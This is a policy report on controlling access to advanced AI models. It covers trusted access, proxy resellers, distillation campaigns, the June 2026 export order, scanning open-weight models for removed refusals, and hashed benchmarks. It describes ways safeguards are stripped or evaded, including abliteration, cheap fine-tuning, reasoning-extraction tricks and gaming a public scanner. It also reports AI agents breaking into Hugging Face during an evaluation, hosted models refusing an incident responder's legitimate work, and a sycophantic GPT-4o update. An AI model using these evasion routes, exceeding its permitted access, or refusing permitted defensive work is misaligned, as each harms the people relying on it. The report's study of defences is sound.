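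The provider can also send sensitive questions to a weaker model, as Anthropic does with some biology questions to Fable 5. This limits what users can get without the provider having to check who they are, but users may look for a less protected model. According to Anthropic, staff at Zhipu, a Chinese developer, tried in 2026 to collect Fable 5's answers about hacking and gave up because its safeguards made the results worse. They switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, whose safeguards they judged to be weaker.

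Trusted access gives vetted users capabilities that the public doesn't get. Anthropic's Mythos 5 is available only this way, and Fable 5 is its public version (Brennan Center, 2026). In June 2026, entry to two such programmes depended on the government as well as the company. The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models first to a small group of partners that the federal government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

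Conditions like these favour established organisations with a defensive purpose, but they tell the provider little about the employee who types a request. Anthropic says that people most often set up fraudulent accounts by exploiting security research programmes, educational accounts and start-up schemes. A trusted-access programme therefore needs close monitoring of its own, because its users face fewer blocks and a stolen login is more useful to an attacker.

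Fine-tuning needs separate limits. A provider can choose not to offer it for its strongest models, sell it only to verified customers, or cap the amount of training data. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which fine-tuning on ten examples, costing less than $0.20 through OpenAI's service, was enough to compromise safety training. No practical cap on data would prevent that. A cap could still help prevent customers from restoring a capability that the developer had removed by filtering the original training data, because restoring it usually takes far more text.

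All these limits fail if someone steals the weights. A provider can restrict which staff and machines can read the weights, and can also limit how fast data leaves the computers that store them. Suppose a model has 2 trillion weights of one byte each, and its server can send out only one megabyte per second, which is ample for text answers. Copying the weights would take about 23 days, giving security staff time to notice.

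### Resellers, false accounts and stolen keys

People who can't pass a provider's checks can buy access from resellers called commercial proxy services. These services open thousands of accounts using false identities and fake or stolen payment cards, then spread their customers' requests across the accounts. When the provider bans one account, the service switches to another. Anthropic found a single network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

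Resellers also undermine monitoring, because one customer's requests may be scattered across hundreds of accounts, and a single account may carry requests from many unrelated people. In a case from Anthropic's September report, the operator of a network of fake dating apps used Chinese resellers to rotate its access to Claude. The apps' artificial personas sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks.

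Stolen keys are harder to detect. An API key is a password that lets a program use a model on a customer's account. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for data theft and extortion, stole several keys from businesses and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The account behind a stolen key belongs to a real customer who has already passed the provider's checks, so the main clue is a change in how the account is used.

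To find false accounts, providers look for signs that apparently separate accounts have the same operator. Anthropic's examples include shared payment methods, identical patterns of use, coordinated timing, disposable email addresses and connections routed through home internet addresses. One sign alone is weak evidence. If one account in 1,000 is false, and a sign appears on 80% of false accounts and 5% of honest ones, only about 1.6% of the accounts with that sign will be false. If three independent signs are each this informative, about 80% of the accounts with all three will be false. Real signs are correlated, since people who hide their location may also prefer disposable addresses, so the true figure would be lower.

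Anthropic tries to trace a whole network of accounts to the organisation behind it instead of banning accounts one by one, but even this has limits. When the company banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that it had linked to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

### Distillation by other companies

Some of the resellers' customers are rival AI developers who want a model's answers for distillation, which means training another model on them. Companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic calls distillation illicit when another company does it covertly, without permission and on an industrial scale. This way of reacquiring a capability is especially hard to prevent because the weights never leave the provider and most of the requests look harmless.

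The most valuable material is a model's reasoning, the steps it writes out before an answer, because a student model can learn how to solve problems from it. Companies also had Claude write practice tasks and grade other models' answers. They can use both in reinforcement learning, a type of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. Others forwarded their own users' conversations to Claude and saved the replies. By Anthropic's account, the Chinese developer Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 customer requests in ten days, so people who thought they were using its Kimi model were reading Claude's answers.

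Anthropic's September report describes campaigns by seven Chinese companies since February 2026. It gives totals for five of them.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day | Main method, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million | Collected reasoning to train its Qwen models |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 | Relayed customers' requests and extracted reasoning |
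| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 | Relayed customers' requests and extracted reasoning |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 | Extracted reasoning and used Claude to clean it |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 | Replayed its own users' sessions |

The totals cover different periods, so they are a poor guide to which campaign was most intense. DeepSeek's daily average was about half of Alibaba's, although its total was less than a tenth as large. The number of exchanges also doesn't measure how much ability a student model gained.

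The other two companies were SenseTime and MiniMax. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, who had obtained them from services that logged their users' conversations with Claude. A company that buys transcripts doesn't have to send the requests itself, so the provider can only try to detect the reseller. MiniMax had used a shell company to set up its own reseller, which offered American models but none of MiniMax's.

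### What a distilled model gains and loses

Most of the original model's safeguards don't carry over to a distilled model. Classifiers and account rules stay on the provider's computers. A distilled model could learn to refuse if its training examples included refusals, but a company collecting useful answers has little reason to keep them.

A model may still behave well even if its developer is suspected of distilling it from another model. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* tested models in five scenarios that rewarded lying. Moonshot's Kimi K3 lied in about 1% of trials, close to the rates for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Zhipu's GLM 5.2 lied in 63% to 69% of trials when it had no instructions. These tests measured honesty, not willingness to help with weapons, and K3's honesty may come from Moonshot's own training. K3 is also open-weight, so users can remove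 any refusals it has.

Distillation seems to transfer dangerous capabilities more easily than safeguards. Anthropic found that a distilled model can help achieve dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the exchanges collected to train it contain little about either subject. Anthropic attributes this to general reasoning, which improves performance on nearly every task. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026), a paper with several Anthropic authors, reports that training an open model on a leading model's harmless answers closed about 40% of the gap between them in one hazardous skill. Answers on more distant subjects helped much less.

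Anthropic gives no scores for its own finding, so the size of the effect is unclear. If the effect is large, blocking every dangerous answer would not be enough to stop distillation from spreading a dangerous capability. The student model could combine the reasoning it learned from Claude with facts from its own training data, which Anthropic doesn't control.

Open-weight models are close behind closed models in cyber skills. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, reports test results from the UK government's AI Security Institute. GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, whereas the gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Distillation could have helped narrow the gap, but so could better research or more computing power.

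### Detecting and attributing a campaign

Detection depends on patterns across many requests. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning, which looks ordinary on its own but not when tens of thousands of variations come from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Other signs are a huge volume of requests on a few subjects and content that closely matches what is useful for training. Anthropic also has classifiers that look for attempts to extract Claude's reasoning.

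Investigators need outside information to find out which company is responsible. Anthropic matched details in Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of its senior staff and traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers. It also compared the timing of MiniMax's campaign with MiniMax's published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. In some cases, other companies had seen the same people on their own services.

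Attribution is harder when several companies use the same reseller. Some accounts in the second pool linked to Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so identifying one user of an account does not identify the others.

Providers can also make the answers less useful for training. Claude now gives a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new API accounts from altering earlier parts of a conversation, a common trick for exposing the hidden reasoning. These defences also leave honest customers with less information about how the model reached its answer, and they need frequent testing. One company tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different extraction technique. Most failed, but the company used the successful ones in a larger campaign.

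### Replies and independent evidence

The account records are private, so outsiders can't check most of these attributions. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in them, because the accused companies are its competitors and it was preparing to sell shares to the public when it accused Alibaba. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, asks how well Anthropic's lead can withstand Chinese competition. In the June letter, Anthropic asked Congress for two measures that would also hold back its rivals: penalising companies responsible for distillation and closing loopholes that give Chinese developers access to advanced chips.

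Other American companies have made similar claims. *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026) reports that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American companies' work in a February memo to a congressional committee. According to Anthropic, Google has published its own account of hostile distillation. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have agreed to share information about such attempts. The other companies' accounts offer some corroboration, but all three companies stand to gain from restrictions on Chinese competitors.

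DeepSeek had not publicly answered OpenAI's allegations at the time of Liu's article. Alibaba did not respond to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, instead quote Tian Feng, former dean of a SenseTime research institute, who calls distillation a widely used technique and the allegations an attempt to hold back China's progress. Distillation is certainly common in the United States too. Elon Musk testified that his company had distilled OpenAI's models to develop its own, according to Punto Informatico's *Kimi K3 ha distillato Claude Fable?*

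The most public dispute concerned Kimi K3. On 22 July 2026, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3. China rejected the claim and said its AI sector had progressed independently (The News International, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*, 2026). Fable went public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July, so a Moonshot employee joked that the company must have trained a new model in 15 days (Shen, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, 2026).

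The joke leaves out that Fable was public before a government order took it offline on 12 June. Moonshot therefore had more than a month between first access and launch, though that is still very little time to collect data and train a large model. Anthropic's September report also gives the White House little support. It describes Moonshot's campaign as aimed at Opus models, and the only attempt to distil Fable in the report is Zhipu's.

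Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute, an AI research organisation, doubts that distillation explains K3's abilities at all. He told Punto Informatico that distillation mainly transfers a model's style. The most advanced skills, he said, require reinforcement learning, which would be too slow and expensive to run through another company's service. Anthropic disagrees, saying that distillation in its own tests produced significant gains in reasoning, coding and tool use with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. The two positions are partly compatible, because a company can have Claude write and grade training tasks but run the reinforcement learning itself.

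Independent tests suggest that text from Claude reached K3. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* found that K3 called itself Claude in four of ten trials on 17 July. Three days later it no longer did so, probably because Moonshot had changed the service. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt found that K3 could also reproduce dated version names that Claude models don't use for themselves. Neither result proves distillation, because Claude's writing is all over the internet and a developer may collect it by accident. K3 also used Claude's typical phrases far less often than Claude did.

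US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said officials were finding the "watermarks" of American models on many Chinese ones, according to The Straits Times' *White House accuses China's Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI*. He did not explain what the watermarks were. The evidence that companies collected Claude's answers on a large scale is stronger than the evidence that those answers account for their models' success.

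### The export-control order of June 2026

Governments can also limit access. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. The order applied worldwide, including to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic said it could not block only foreign users at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

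The reported reason was that a blocked capability had become accessible again. According to Mayer Brown, an American company had warned officials that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards and use the models to find unknown software flaws and write working attacks. Cyber Security News (2026) attributes the concerns to Amazon executives and reviewers at the National Security Agency.

On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners from the restrictions on Mythos 5. On 30 June it withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then the company had added more safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

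The order's legal basis was uncertain. The department relied on its powers over emerging technologies and over exports that might help foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown notes that in 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department had advised companies that remote use of software was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote use, which suggests that the department may not have had it already. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

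The episode also showed that a provider can exclude a group only if it already knows which users belong to it. Another law firm's briefing, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises companies to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. But nationality is a poor substitute for evidence of risk, because the order would have cut off a Canadian office worker while leaving an American criminal with access.

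### Government access before release

Ten days before that order, President Trump had issued an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which developers share advanced models with the government before release. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* quotes a critic who says the review would take 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier draft, and objects that its details are classified. Just Security notes that the executive order does not create mandatory licensing, which would need a basis in existing law or a new act of Congress.

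Refusing may be difficult in practice. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, two weeks after the action against Anthropic. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only" and says the administration reportedly completed it in early August without publishing it.

A review before release also misses later changes to a model. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* warns against deciding which models to review solely by the computing power used to train them, and recommends that the review framework also detect significant changes from post-training. Otherwise the government could approve a model and not learn when an update restores a capability the developer had removed.

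### The case against tight limits

Access limits burden legitimate users and may not provide much protection. A microbiologist may have to prove their identity, wait for approval or use a weaker model. Large institutions can handle this more easily than independent researchers or small companies, and people in blocked countries can't apply at all. If the procedure is too slow, some users will turn to resellers or open-weight models, where the original provider can't monitor them.

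*The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that restricting open weights does not solve the problem of harmful fine-tuning, because providers of hosted models also sell fine-tuning. This is a good reason to limit hosted fine-tuning, but a less convincing one against keeping weights private, because a hosted provider can test the altered model and withdraw it.

Tight limits also give a few companies and officials power over who can use an important technology. Companies' positions on these limits tend to match their business interests. Anthropic and OpenAI, which sell access to their models, favour keeping the most advanced ones closed, while Meta, Nvidia and Hugging Face favour open weights, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*.

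A government that controls access could also use that power arbitrarily or for political ends. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the June order arbitrary because no formal test or agreed threshold preceded it. The administration was already in conflict with Anthropic, so outsiders could not easily tell whether it was acting for safety or to punish the company. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that any regulatory choke point will eventually become a political tool for whichever administration inherits it. Published criteria and a right of appeal would reduce this danger, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government did not publish the June order.

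Whether a limit is worth its downsides depends partly on how long it can work. If open-weight models match closed ones in cyber skills after four to seven months, restricting access to those skills mainly gives defenders time to fix their systems. They can use that time only if they have access to the model. For the first two weeks of the June order, the organisations that protect critical infrastructure, like everyone else, had no access to Mythos 5.

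## What can be watched after weights are released

Access limits have no effect on a model that people have already downloaded. The developer gets no logs of their requests and has no accounts to ban. The developer can publish a repaired version, but only users who want the repair will install it, and the old version stays in circulation.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference between hosted and open-weight models with two examples from OpenAI. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update to GPT-4o, a hosted model, flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI switched everyone back to the previous version. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released in August 2025. People were soon downloading that model from Hugging Face over 3 million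 times a month.

Reporting a flaw also achieves less after weights are released. In September 2026 the security company Mindgard got Moonshot's open-weight Kimi 2.6 to give dangerous information about bombs and chemical weapons. Mindgard alerted Moonshot but had not heard back, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Even a quick fix would have covered only Moonshot's own service and people who downloaded the new version. A licence can forbid harmful uses, but Tse and colleagues note that such terms don't reliably carry over when someone uploads an altered copy.

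### Watching public model libraries

What people publish is the easiest thing to monitor. Hugging Face listed about 600 abliterated models in 2024 and over 6,000 in May 2026, according to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. By October, CBS News found more than 8,000 under the search term "abliterated". *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) cites a 2025 survey that found 8,608 collections of model files with weakened safeguards. That survey covered every method of removing safeguards, so its total isn't comparable with the counts of abliterated models. It also found that the altered models complied with 74% to 80% of unsafe requests, compared with 19% for the originals.

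One popular removal tool accounts for a large share of the supply. Its developer told the Financial Times in May 2026 that people had used it to make more than 3,500 models since its release in 2025, and that users had downloaded them 13 million times, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. The developer's figures average about 3,700 downloads per model, but one person or automated system can download the same model many times.

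A search by name finds only models whose uploaders advertise the change. An uploader can avoid detection by leaving the word out of the name or sharing the file elsewhere. Nobody knows how many altered models are unlabelled, so nobody can calculate what share the search finds. The results include models too weak to help with anything dangerous, and probably several copies of some models in different file formats. They also don't show why people want the models. Security researchers use models that don't refuse requests too, and police may use them to simulate terrorist attacks.

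A model library could test uploads instead of relying on their names. Casper and colleagues point out that sites such as Hugging Face already struggle to find models that break their rules, and that tests involving fine-tuning are expensive to run on thousands of models. It would therefore make sense to test altered versions of the most capable models first, and to start soon after those models are released. The removal tool's developer says he stripped the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

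### Tracing where a model came from

An uploader can rename a model, but its origin may still be identifiable from its weights. A developer can add a watermark before release to help identify the model later. Some watermarks are applied by the software that chooses each word of an answer, so a user can avoid them by switching to other software. Watermarks in the weights are more durable. For example, the developer can train the model to give an unusual answer to a secret question, or add a faint pattern of noise across the weights and check for it later.

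Casper and colleagues report that watermarks meant to identify a model's text can become undetectable after compression, fine-tuning, pruning (deleting some of the weights) or merging with another model. Some noise patterns in the weights survive better, but distillation or a combination of changes can still defeat them. Researchers have no standard test of how well watermarks survive realistic sequences of changes, such as compression followed by fine-tuning, so there is no general accuracy figure. A developer who wants to rely on a watermark has to measure its error rates under the changes that users are likely to make.

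Fingerprinting uses patterns that ordinary training leaves in the weights, so it works even if the developer added no mark. Researchers have built statistical tests of whether two models came from separate training runs, and have reconstructed family trees of models from their weights alone. Comparing two models takes little compute, but mapping all of Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons, and thousands of new models may be uploaded every day.

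To monitor for the return of dangerous capabilities, a model library only needs to compare new models with the originals capable enough to cause concern. If it receives 5,000 models a day and there are 20 such originals, it needs to make 100,000 comparisons a day. But current methods handle merged models poorly, because these have several parents, and they are not built to withstand deliberate attempts to disguise a model's origin. Distilled models are even harder to trace, since they need not share any weights with the original. Casper and colleagues mention a newer method that compares models by their answers and might help trace distilled models.

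A fingerprint match can show that a model descends from a particular original, but not what the model can do. A customer-service assistant and a model altered to help with cyberattacks can descend from the same original and match it equally well. Fingerprints are therefore most useful for choosing which uploads to test, and for finding other copies of a model once a tester has identified it as dangerous.

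### Scanning weights for lost refusals

A cloud company that runs other people's models may have access to weights that never appear in a public library. Messenger, who works at Google Cloud, published an open-source scanner in August 2026 that such a company could use. The scanner relies on the clear difference that safety training usually creates between a model's activations on harmful and harmless requests. Removing the training often makes that difference less clear.

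The scanner runs 16 pairs of similar prompts through the model for each of three subjects: harmful content, attempts to override the model's instructions, and requests it should refuse. In one pair, the first prompt asks how to build a bomb at home and the second how to build a birdhouse. By comparing average activations, as abliteration does, the scanner finds the direction in a middle layer that separates the harmful prompts from the harmless ones. It then measures how far apart the two groups lie along that direction:

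separation = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) / s

The two μ values are the groups' average positions, and s is the typical spread within a group. A model passes with a separation above 3.5, gets a warning between 2 and 3.5, and fails below 2. A second, optional check compares the model with its original version. Their directions must have a similarity above 0.8, where 1 means identical, and the separation must have changed by less than 20%.

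Messenger tried the first check on 14 models with 1 to 9 billion weights. He also recorded how many of 20 harmful requests each model complied with.

| Models | Separation on harmful content | Harmful requests complied with | First check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six ordinary chat models | 4.55 to 8.37 | 5% to 57% | All pass |
| One Mistral chat model | 1.39 | 95% | Fails |
| Two models before any safety training | 0.48 and 0.69 | 88% and 75% | Both fail |
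| Two models trained on data without refusals | 1.32 and 1.38 | 95% and 82% | Both fail |
| An abliterated Llama model | 3.33 | 93% | Warning |
| An abliterated Gemma model | 4.54 | 100% | Passes |
| An uncensored fine-tune of Llama | 5.45 | 97% | Passes |

To estimate accuracy, Messenger set the thresholds using 13 of the models, classified the remaining one, and repeated this for each model. The scanner classified 10 of the 14 models correctly (71%). Two of the four errors are debatable. The Mistral model counted as safe because of its label, although it complied with nearly everything, and the scanner rated the abliterated Llama model as worse than its label implied. The first check flagged six of the eight models that complied with at least 75% of harmful requests, and none of the other six.

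That is a better result, but Messenger chose the limits of 3.5 and 2 using these same 14 models. The measurements are also noisy, because a different set of 16 prompt pairs would give a different separation. Messenger recommends using the lower end of each model's margin of error, which would put four of the six ordinary chat models below the pass mark.

The two altered models that passed are the more serious problem. At the layer the scanner selected, the abliterated Gemma model's similarity to the original was 0.83 and its separation had changed by about 15%, both within the limits, although Messenger reports that the second check catches this model. The similarity fell as low as 0.70 only in other layers. A stricter limit would catch the model but might also flag harmless fine-tuning. Messenger's comparisons don't show whether it would, because all three altered models compared with an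 original or close relative had weakened safeguards. Neither check caught the uncensored fine-tune, whose activations still separated harmful from harmless requests almost as clearly as the original's.

The scanner is public, so someone can also check that an altered model passes before uploading it. A host can make evasion harder by also sending every model some harmful requests, which would have exposed both models that passed the scan. An attacker could still train a model to refuse the usual test questions. A scan takes 10 to 40 seconds on a data-centre chip, and 20 requests add two or three minutes, so about a dozen chips could check 5,000 models of this size a day.

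Both checks test whether a model's refusals have weakened, so a model that had regained hazardous knowledge but kept its refusals could pass. Hosts also cannot scan models run on private computers.

### Inferring misuse from hosted models

The only evidence of private use is indirect. Tse and colleagues suggest using abuse of comparable hosted models as a signal. Such abuse can show what kinds of harm people attempt and which tasks they need help with, but not who is using a downloaded model or how many people are.

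Tse and colleagues do not measure how well this works, and doing so would be difficult because nobody knows the true rate of private misuse. Users of hosted and open models also differ in a way that biases the estimate. People whose requests a hosted model refuses have a reason to switch to an open one, as the platform's developers did in Anthropic's chikungunya case when they rerouted refused requests to another company's model. A fall in abuse on a hosted service may therefore mean that people have given up or moved somewhere nobody can watch them.

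Online forums provide some further clues. WXXI News describes a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" model to research explosives, and a cybercrime forum user who recommended a removal tool to someone planning scam calls. Such posts are evidence of interest, but their claims may be false, and the posts don't show how common the behaviour is.

### Testing the worst case before release

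A developer can partly make up for this lack of visibility by attacking its own model while it can still withhold the weights. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this with gpt-oss-120b. The researchers assumed an attacker with technical expertise, specialised data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to train such a model from scratch.

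The researchers first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests, which reduced refusals to nearly zero and left its general abilities about the same. They then trained one version to be as good as possible at biology, with access to a web browser, and another at hacking challenges, with access to a browser and a command line. They compared both with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

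The fine-tuned model scored one point above o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and below it on the other three. On four tests from SecureBio, a non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 on average and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1, a leading open-weight model. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. Most of the improvement over the released model came from removing refusals and adding the browser.

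Training on 264 hacking challenges made little difference. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and neither this model nor o3 could break into any of five simulated networks without hints. The researchers estimated that the model would need about 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. Someone searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but an intruder trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably couldn't.

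OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach "High" in either field, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The study contributed to the decision to release the weights.

The result is an estimate of what a strong attacker could do in August 2025, and it is probably low. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small, that their tools were simple, and that they did not try training the model on the documents that had been filtered out. The weights of gpt-oss are fixed, but attackers can now use better agent software and have stronger models write their training data. The weights cannot be recalled, but repeating the test with current methods would help defenders know what to prepare for and help OpenAI learn how far off its first estimate was before it releases another model.

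The study also compared gpt-oss with existing open-weight models and found that gpt-oss added little risk. If anything, the comparison overstated the added risk, because the researchers did not fine-tune the other models. But a developer who considers only added risk can approve every release in a long series. If each of ten models scores three points higher than the last, each increase looks small, but the total is 30 points. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend judging the absolute level of risk as well.

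Few developers publish results from hostile fine-tuning tests. Casper and colleagues reviewed the documentation of ten widely downloaded language models from 2025 and found such results only for gpt-oss. The other developers may have run these tests without reporting them.

A staged release gives the developer some real-world evidence before it publishes the weights, which can't be undone. Zhipu, whose staff co-wrote the framework by Tse and colleagues, did this with GLM-5.3 in 2026. Vetted security partners tested the model first. Zhipu then offered it more widely as a hosted model, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. During the hosted stage a developer can read logs and close accounts, but attackers may wait for the weights.

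### The dispute over open weights

In July 2026 the release of Kimi K3 led US officials to consider restricting Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July a group of technology companies responded with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The letter had 25 signatories that day (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*) and 77 three days later (PPC Land). OpenAI and Google did not sign at first but soon joined. An August version lists about 270 names.

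The signatories accept that developers lose control of released weights and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". They still argue that a ban would be a mistake, because attackers already use advanced AI and defenders need models of similar ability. Closed models can also fail or suffer breaches that outsiders cannot detect, and relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. With open weights, many more people can look for flaws and develop safeguards.

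Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a post on Anthropic's site on 27 July that the company had never called for a ban. He described open-weight models without dangerous capabilities as "a public good", and argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about criminals or terrorists. He wants mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and thinks it would have to include China to be effective.

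Amodei disagrees with the letter about who benefits from wide access. He thinks open weights are at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop and help attackers more than defenders as to do the opposite. His main example is biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. The argument is weaker for software, where defenders can sometimes fix a flaw within days of finding it.

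An intrusion at Hugging Face that same month supports the signatories' point about defenders. According to OpenAI, its AI agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July while trying to solve tasks in an evaluation. Hugging Face's security team first tried to investigate with Claude Opus and Fable, which refused much of the work (Fortune, 2026). The team then ran Zhipu's open-weight GLM 5.2 on its own computers to analyse more than 17,000 log records. According to The Stack, Hugging Face said the hosted models' safeguards could not distinguish "an incident responder from an attacker".

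Trusted access might have solved the problem if Hugging Face had arranged it beforehand, and OpenAI has since added the company to its trusted access programme for cybersecurity. But a victim under attack can't wait for approval, and many organisations will never have applied. The case is weaker evidence about whether open weights help defenders more than attackers, since attackers can download GLM 5.2 too. It also doesn't show that open weights caused the danger, because the intruding agents ran on OpenAI's own models.

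Both sides support testing, but they differ on when restrictions should begin. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", whereas Amodei wants testing before release. Waiting for demonstrated harm works only if someone can observe it, and much of the misuse of downloaded models may stay hidden until after an attack. Testing first avoids that delay, but the developer then has to decide from an estimate that better attack methods can prove wrong after the weights are out.

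## What has to stay secret, and from whom

Both the decision to release a model and the monitoring that follows rely on evidence that is risky to publish. Readers can learn about weapons from a test of weapons knowledge. Users' conversations are private, companies don't want rivals to copy their methods, and a detailed description of a monitor helps people get around it. But people without the evidence can't repeat a test, investigate a user or judge whether a provider is doing enough.

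### Tests that could teach

Publishing a set of hard questions about making a biological weapon, along with the correct answers, would amount to publishing a short manual. The specialists who write these tests therefore share them with very few people. As a result, other researchers can't repeat the tests or check whether the questions were hard enough.

One solution is to ask proxy questions, which cover knowledge close to the dangerous part but leave that part out. A question might cover a standard laboratory technique, for example, without mentioning the microbe that makes it dangerous. WMDP uses proxy questions on background and neighbouring subjects, and its most sensitive questions were removed before release. Anyone can run the test, so different laboratories can compare results.

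A proxy score is useful only as long as it rises and falls with the dangerous skill. It probably does in ordinary models, since a model that knows the background tends to know more of the dangerous material too. Unlearning can break that link, because training a model to fail on material like the public questions may lower the score but leave the most dangerous knowledge in place. Only a private test of that knowledge would reveal this.

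*Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposes publishing the real questions with hashed answers. A hash function turns any text into a string of characters that can't practically be turned back into the text. Websites use hashes to check passwords without storing them. The tester hashes the model's answer and compares the result with the published hash. A match means the answer is right, but a mismatch rules out only that one answer.

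A toy hash function could start with the question's number. For each letter of the answer, it multiplies the current number by 31, adds the letter's place in the alphabet, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 1,009. If the answer to question 7 is "tin", the tester publishes 16.

| Question | Answer tried | Hash | Matches the published 16? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | tin | 16 | Yes |
| 7 | zinc | 652 | No |
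| 7 | tins | 515 | No |
| 8 | tin | 546 | Different question |

The method needs questions with one exact answer, such as the standard name of a chemical, because even a nearly right answer like "Tins" fails. The question's number is part of the calculation, so "Tin" gives a different hash for question 8. Bricman uses the full text of each question for the same purpose. If the hash didn't depend on the question, an attacker could hash a long list of likely answers once and use the results to look up the answer to every question.

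Attackers can still hash guesses until one matches. Bricman suggests a deliberately slow hash function, set so that each guess takes about a minute on one core of an ordinary processor. A yes-or-no question then takes at most two minutes to crack, and a question with four options takes at most four. If the answer is one of 100,000 known chemicals, trying them all takes about 1,667 hours on one core. At five cents per core-hour, that would cost about $83, and with 100 cores it would take less than a day.

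An attacker can shorten the search by using a language model to rank the guesses. If the right answer is among the model's top 100, the attacker can find it in less than two hours. Bricman replies that a model that can narrow the search this far already has some of the knowledge, and that the aim is only to make cracking the answers less attractive than looking elsewhere.

Hashing also hides the answers from the people who run the test. Each expert hashes their own answers, and the coordinator keeps only the questions on which enough experts' hashes agree. But everyone can read the questions, and a well-chosen question may hint at which step matters. The method can't grade written explanations, so it gives little evidence of whether a model could guide someone through a procedure. It also doesn't detect a model that deliberately answers wrongly.

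When test questions are state secrets or too dangerous to publish in any form, a government can run the test itself. The US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, began testing Anthropic's Claude in a classified setting in 2024. Officials in such a setting can ask about real designs, but they may only be able to give the company a general result. Engineers who don't know which answers caused concern will struggle to fix the problem, and they can't repeat the test after each update. Bricman also worries that compulsory closed-door testing could slow development and erode trust. It would make sense to run proxy or hashed tests after every change and save classified tests for new models and suspicious results.

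### Users' conversations

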